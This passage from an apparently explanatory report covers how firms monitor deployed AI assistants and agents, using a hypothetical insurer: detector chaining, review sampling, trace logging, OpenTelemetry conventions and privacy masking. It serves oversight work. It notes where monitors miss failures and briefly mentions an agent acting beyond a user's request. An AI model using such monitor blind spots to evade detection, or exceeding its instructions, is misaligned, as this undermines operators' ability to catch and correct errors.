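| 0.2 | 7,067 | 4,140 | 560 | 83% |
| 0.56 | 17,996 | 4,302 | 1,115 | 86% |

The insurer added the second detector to save reviewers time, but at a correlation of 0.56 it removes less than a tenth of their work. Recall is slightly better than with independent detectors, because the two detectors tend to recognise the same failures.

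A vendor's benchmark won't reveal this problem if it measures the second detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary answers. The insurer has to measure that rate on false alarms from its own first detector. Labelling 200 of the first detector's alerts takes ten hours, and about 163 of them will be false. If the second detector also flags eight of those false alarms, it works as planned. If it flags 147, the insurer should try a different type of check, such as a rule that uses the policy database.

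Chaining detectors can also reduce the computing needed for monitoring. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic cut the extra computing for one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share it flagged. Anything the light check misses never reaches the second analysis, so the light check needs high recall even if it raises many false alarms.

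### Checking everything or a sample

With 250 hours a day, the insurer's reviewers can read 5,000 calls. They could read alerts, a random sample of all calls, or a sample weighted towards risky ones. For the weighted sample, suppose 2% of calls (20,000) involve refused claims or large payments, and 3% of these go wrong. The reviewers would read 4,000 of these high-risk calls and 1,000 of the others.

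| What reviewers read | Failures found a day | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from detectors that check every call | About 4,000 | Those the detectors don't recognise, often of the same kind every day |
| A random sample | About 25 | Nearly all individual failures, and most faults in small groups |
| A risk-weighted sample | About 125 | Most individual failures, and faults in calls that nobody thought risky |

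The alerts are best for finding individual failures, but they can't show how many the detectors missed, which reviewers can estimate from a random sample of calls. If the reviewers spend a tenth of their time on random calls, they read about 15,000 in a month and find about 75 failures. The share of these failures that the detectors had flagged is a rough estimate of recall, and the unflagged ones show what kinds of error the detectors miss.

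A risk-weighted sample exaggerates the overall failure rate unless the insurer corrects for the weighting. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that reviewers read call *i*, each failure they find stands for 1/*q<sub>i</sub>* failures, and the estimated rate over *N* calls is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failures found}} \frac{1}{q_i}$$

In the estimate of total daily failures, each failure found among the high-risk calls counts as five, and each one found among the other calls counts as 980. Reviewers find only four or five failures a day among the other calls, and one more would raise the estimate by 980. The insurer therefore needs at least a week of results before it can trust the estimate.

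The insurer can have people read a sample of calls and still log every call. Complete logging matters most for agents. Google's tracing system Dapper recorded one trace in 1,024. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) explains that this is enough to find a slowdown, which will recur in later traces, but it leaves out 99.9% of the records of who authorised each action. A shop that logged one refund in 1,024 would almost certainly have no record of a $60 refund that a customer disputes.

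Srikumar and Nguyen recommend more monitoring for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings. They also advise against logging every reasoning step and tool call, because storing and processing it all becomes impractical. They seem too pessimistic about storage. If each call contains about 20 kilobytes of text, one million calls a day produce 20 gigabytes, or 3.6 terabytes in six months, which fits on a single disk. Searching and analysing the text costs more. The insurer can send only the short fields to its search tool and keep the full text in cheap storage.

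Monitoring bills can still be unexpectedly high. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. In 57% of their organisations, observability cost more than the infrastructure it monitored, and half had received a surprise bill for it that year.

### Whether only AI can monitor AI

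Reading all one million calls would take people 50,000 hours a day, so the insurer would need more than 8,000 reviewers on duty. If it wants to catch individual errors in free text, it needs models to do most of the reading.

Much of the remaining monitoring needs no AI. Ordinary code can compare every refund with the payment ledger or check every answer for stray characters, at any volume and almost no cost. People can also estimate the overall failure rate without a model by reviewing a random sample of calls. With a sample of 5,000, they can estimate a rate of 0.5% to within about 0.2 percentage points, even if the insurer makes a billion calls a day.

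People also have to decide what counts as a failure. A reviewer may have to judge whether an agent that flagged a bank's new client made a defensible decision or a discriminatory one, which takes knowledge of banking as well as practice with alerts, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes a gap between what a user asks an agent to do and what it does. A judge model can compare the agent's actions with the written request, but if the request left something out, the person who made it may be the only one who knows what they wanted.

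Firms that use AI agents for monitoring also have to check the agents' work. In Splunk's survey, 62% of respondents frequently relied on AI agents to work out why their systems had broken, but more than half had no way to measure whether the agents were right. Most said agents helped them spot problems sooner, though 14% said recovery had become slower. Engineers also spend time checking an agent's reasoning before they trust its diagnosis, and a firm that counts only the hours its agents save will overlook that time.

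Alerts also need an owner. In the same survey, 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined owner for monitoring AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* adds that 42% said their main difficulty in observing AI was that another team was responsible for it. If an agent sends thousands of requests a minute to one of the insurer's systems, engineers may treat it as a performance fault and security staff as an attack. The insurer needs to decide in advance who can stop the agent.

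### Grouping tasks by shared ability

A firm that uses one model for many tasks can sometimes detect a fault sooner by combining results across those tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals do this by monitoring shared capabilities, such as summarising, translating or extracting information, instead of each task separately.

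Their reasoning starts with older medical models, which developers trained for one task on one group of patients. These models get worse as the patients change, so hospitals watch each one for that decline. A large language model wasn't trained this way, so a hospital can't assume it will decline in the same way. A weakness in one of its abilities can affect every task that relies on that ability.

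In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write up doctors' conversations with patients, and draft discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for any one task to show a trend. When the hospital examines the omissions from all three tasks together, it finds that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and it adds a step that shortens long inputs.

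Combining flags across tasks can reveal an increase that would look like chance in any one task. Suppose three tasks each normally produce four flags a week, and one week each produces seven. If flags arrive independently, a single task will produce seven or more in 11% of normal weeks, so nobody would investigate. The three tasks together would produce 21 or more, instead of the usual 12, in only about 1% of normal weeks.

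Combining tasks can also hide a fault that affects only one of them. If one task produces ten flags and the other two still produce four each, the chance of a count that high for the first task is only 0.8%. But the chance of a total as high as 18 is about 6%, so the combined figure might not raise an alarm. A firm should therefore check both the separate and the combined figures, and allow for the extra false alarms from running more tests.

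Kellogg and colleagues have not tested the method. They acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities and that very risky uses will probably still need their own monitoring and human oversight. For other uses, they suggest that judge models and automatic measures screen the output and people review what is flagged. They also recommend that hospital staff regularly practice working without AI, because a hospital may be unable to take a faulty model offline if its staff have lost the skill to do the work themselves. An insurer whose fallback is to send callers to adjusters would need to give the adjusters the same kind of practice.

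### What Salesforce built

In *Detecting OpenAI & AI Provider Issues in Under 10 Minutes* (Chang and Iyer), Salesforce, a business software company, describes its system for monitoring AI providers. The engineer responsible explains that staff used to check each provider's status page by hand and often learned of faults from customers. The new dashboard cut response times from more than an hour to between five and ten minutes. In a complete outage, a firm that makes one million calls a day would have about 42,000 failed calls after an hour and about 7,000 after ten minutes.

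Salesforce's monitoring system collects status information directly from providers that offer a suitable interface and copies it from the web pages of those that don't. It also sends test prompts to the models every minute, because providers often report outages late. If the company's own traffic shows problems while a provider reports normal service, the system alerts the engineers. One test prompt a minute is 1,440 a day, which would cost at most $14.40 per endpoint if each prompt cost no more than one cent.

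Early versions of Salesforce's monitoring system raised so many false alarms that engineers ignored some of them. The team reduced false alarms by 60% by comparing signals from several providers and learning from past incidents how much a service normally fluctuates. The monitoring records also helped Salesforce in its dealings with OpenAI, which moved the company to a more stable group of servers. A small customer with equally good records might not get the same treatment.

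Chang and Iyer report that the system detects 99.9% of incidents before customers notice, but they don't explain how they measured this or how many incidents there were. At that rate, customers notice first in one incident out of a thousand, so Salesforce would need records of at least a thousand incidents to observe the rate. Those records would leave out failures that nobody reported. The figure also doesn't cover wrong answers, because the system monitors whether services are available and fast. Engineering accounts rarely include missed failures, so a firm that copies a design like this one has to measure them itself.

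### A common format for traces

A monitor for agents needs traces it can read, but different software records the same event in different ways. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, is trying to standardize the field names in these records. Its 2025 post *AI Agent Observability* explains that a shared format would let firms change monitoring tools without being tied to one vendor's records. The post also distinguishes agent frameworks (ready-made software for building agents) that produce these records themselves from those that need a separate library.

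The standard has changed with almost every version. Greptime (2026) lists the changes from version 1.37 to 1.41, which include a new name for the field that identifies the provider, a record for each document search, and a count of reasoning tokens. The project moved the AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they still had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. Software that used version 1.36 or earlier keeps using the old names by default, under the transition plan in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

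These differences can hide faults. Anhaia's *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026* gives a developer's account of a dashboard that misses 40% of records because one software kit uses a different name for the field that identifies the model. If an insurer's assistant used that kit, a rise in the assistant's refusals would not appear on the dashboard. The insurer can avoid this by translating all field names into its own format as the records arrive.

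A common format also doesn't help if the software never records an event. The Partnership on AI report *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* (2026) finds that today's agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records firms need to monitor agents. Before choosing a framework, a shop could run one test refund and check that the trace contains the amount, the order, the result of every tool call and the identity of anyone who approved the refund.

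### Customer data in the logs

OpenTelemetry's conventions record the model's name and token counts by default, but include full prompts, answers and tool results only if the firm opts in, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. Leaving these out protects customers but makes wrong answers hard to investigate. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, points out that engineers rarely need to read the data to fix a slow database query, but usually need the actual prompt and answer to explain a bad response.

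An insurer can store the text but replace names, policy numbers and bank details before the text leaves the insurer's systems. Deleting these details instead can hide a serious fault. If the assistant read one customer's policy to another, blank spaces would not show that the policy numbers differed, but giving each number its own consistent code would. The insurer should also limit who can read the full text and delete it on a fixed date. If a judge model runs on another company's servers, that company receives customers' data too.

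### What small firms can afford

Small firms have far fewer alerts to review. A firm with 1,000 calls a day and the same failure rate has about five failures a day. The detector from the earlier example would raise about 24 alerts, which one person could review in 73 minutes, so the firm doesn't need a second detector.

The software is affordable too. Langfuse, a widely used tool for recording and evaluating traces, has an open-source core, as Monte Carlo notes, and a firm can run it on its own server. Langfuse can also mask sensitive data before sending it, according to Oracle A-Team. Future AGI lists a hosted service at $29 to $49 a month per user. At the prices above, judging every answer would cost between about one cent and $4 a day, and running a set of 600 probe questions once a week would cost $6.

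The harder problem for a small firm is finding someone to set up the tools, write the rules and label answers. A firm that can do only a few things should log every call, put hard limits on payments, set a spending limit, and read 50 randomly chosen answers a week, which takes two and a half hours.

A small firm also takes longer to notice a decline. To detect a rise in its failure rate from 0.5% to 1% with the usual test, it needs about 4,700 scored answers from before the change and another 4,700 from after it. The large insurer gets 4,700 answers in seven minutes, but the small firm needs almost five days.
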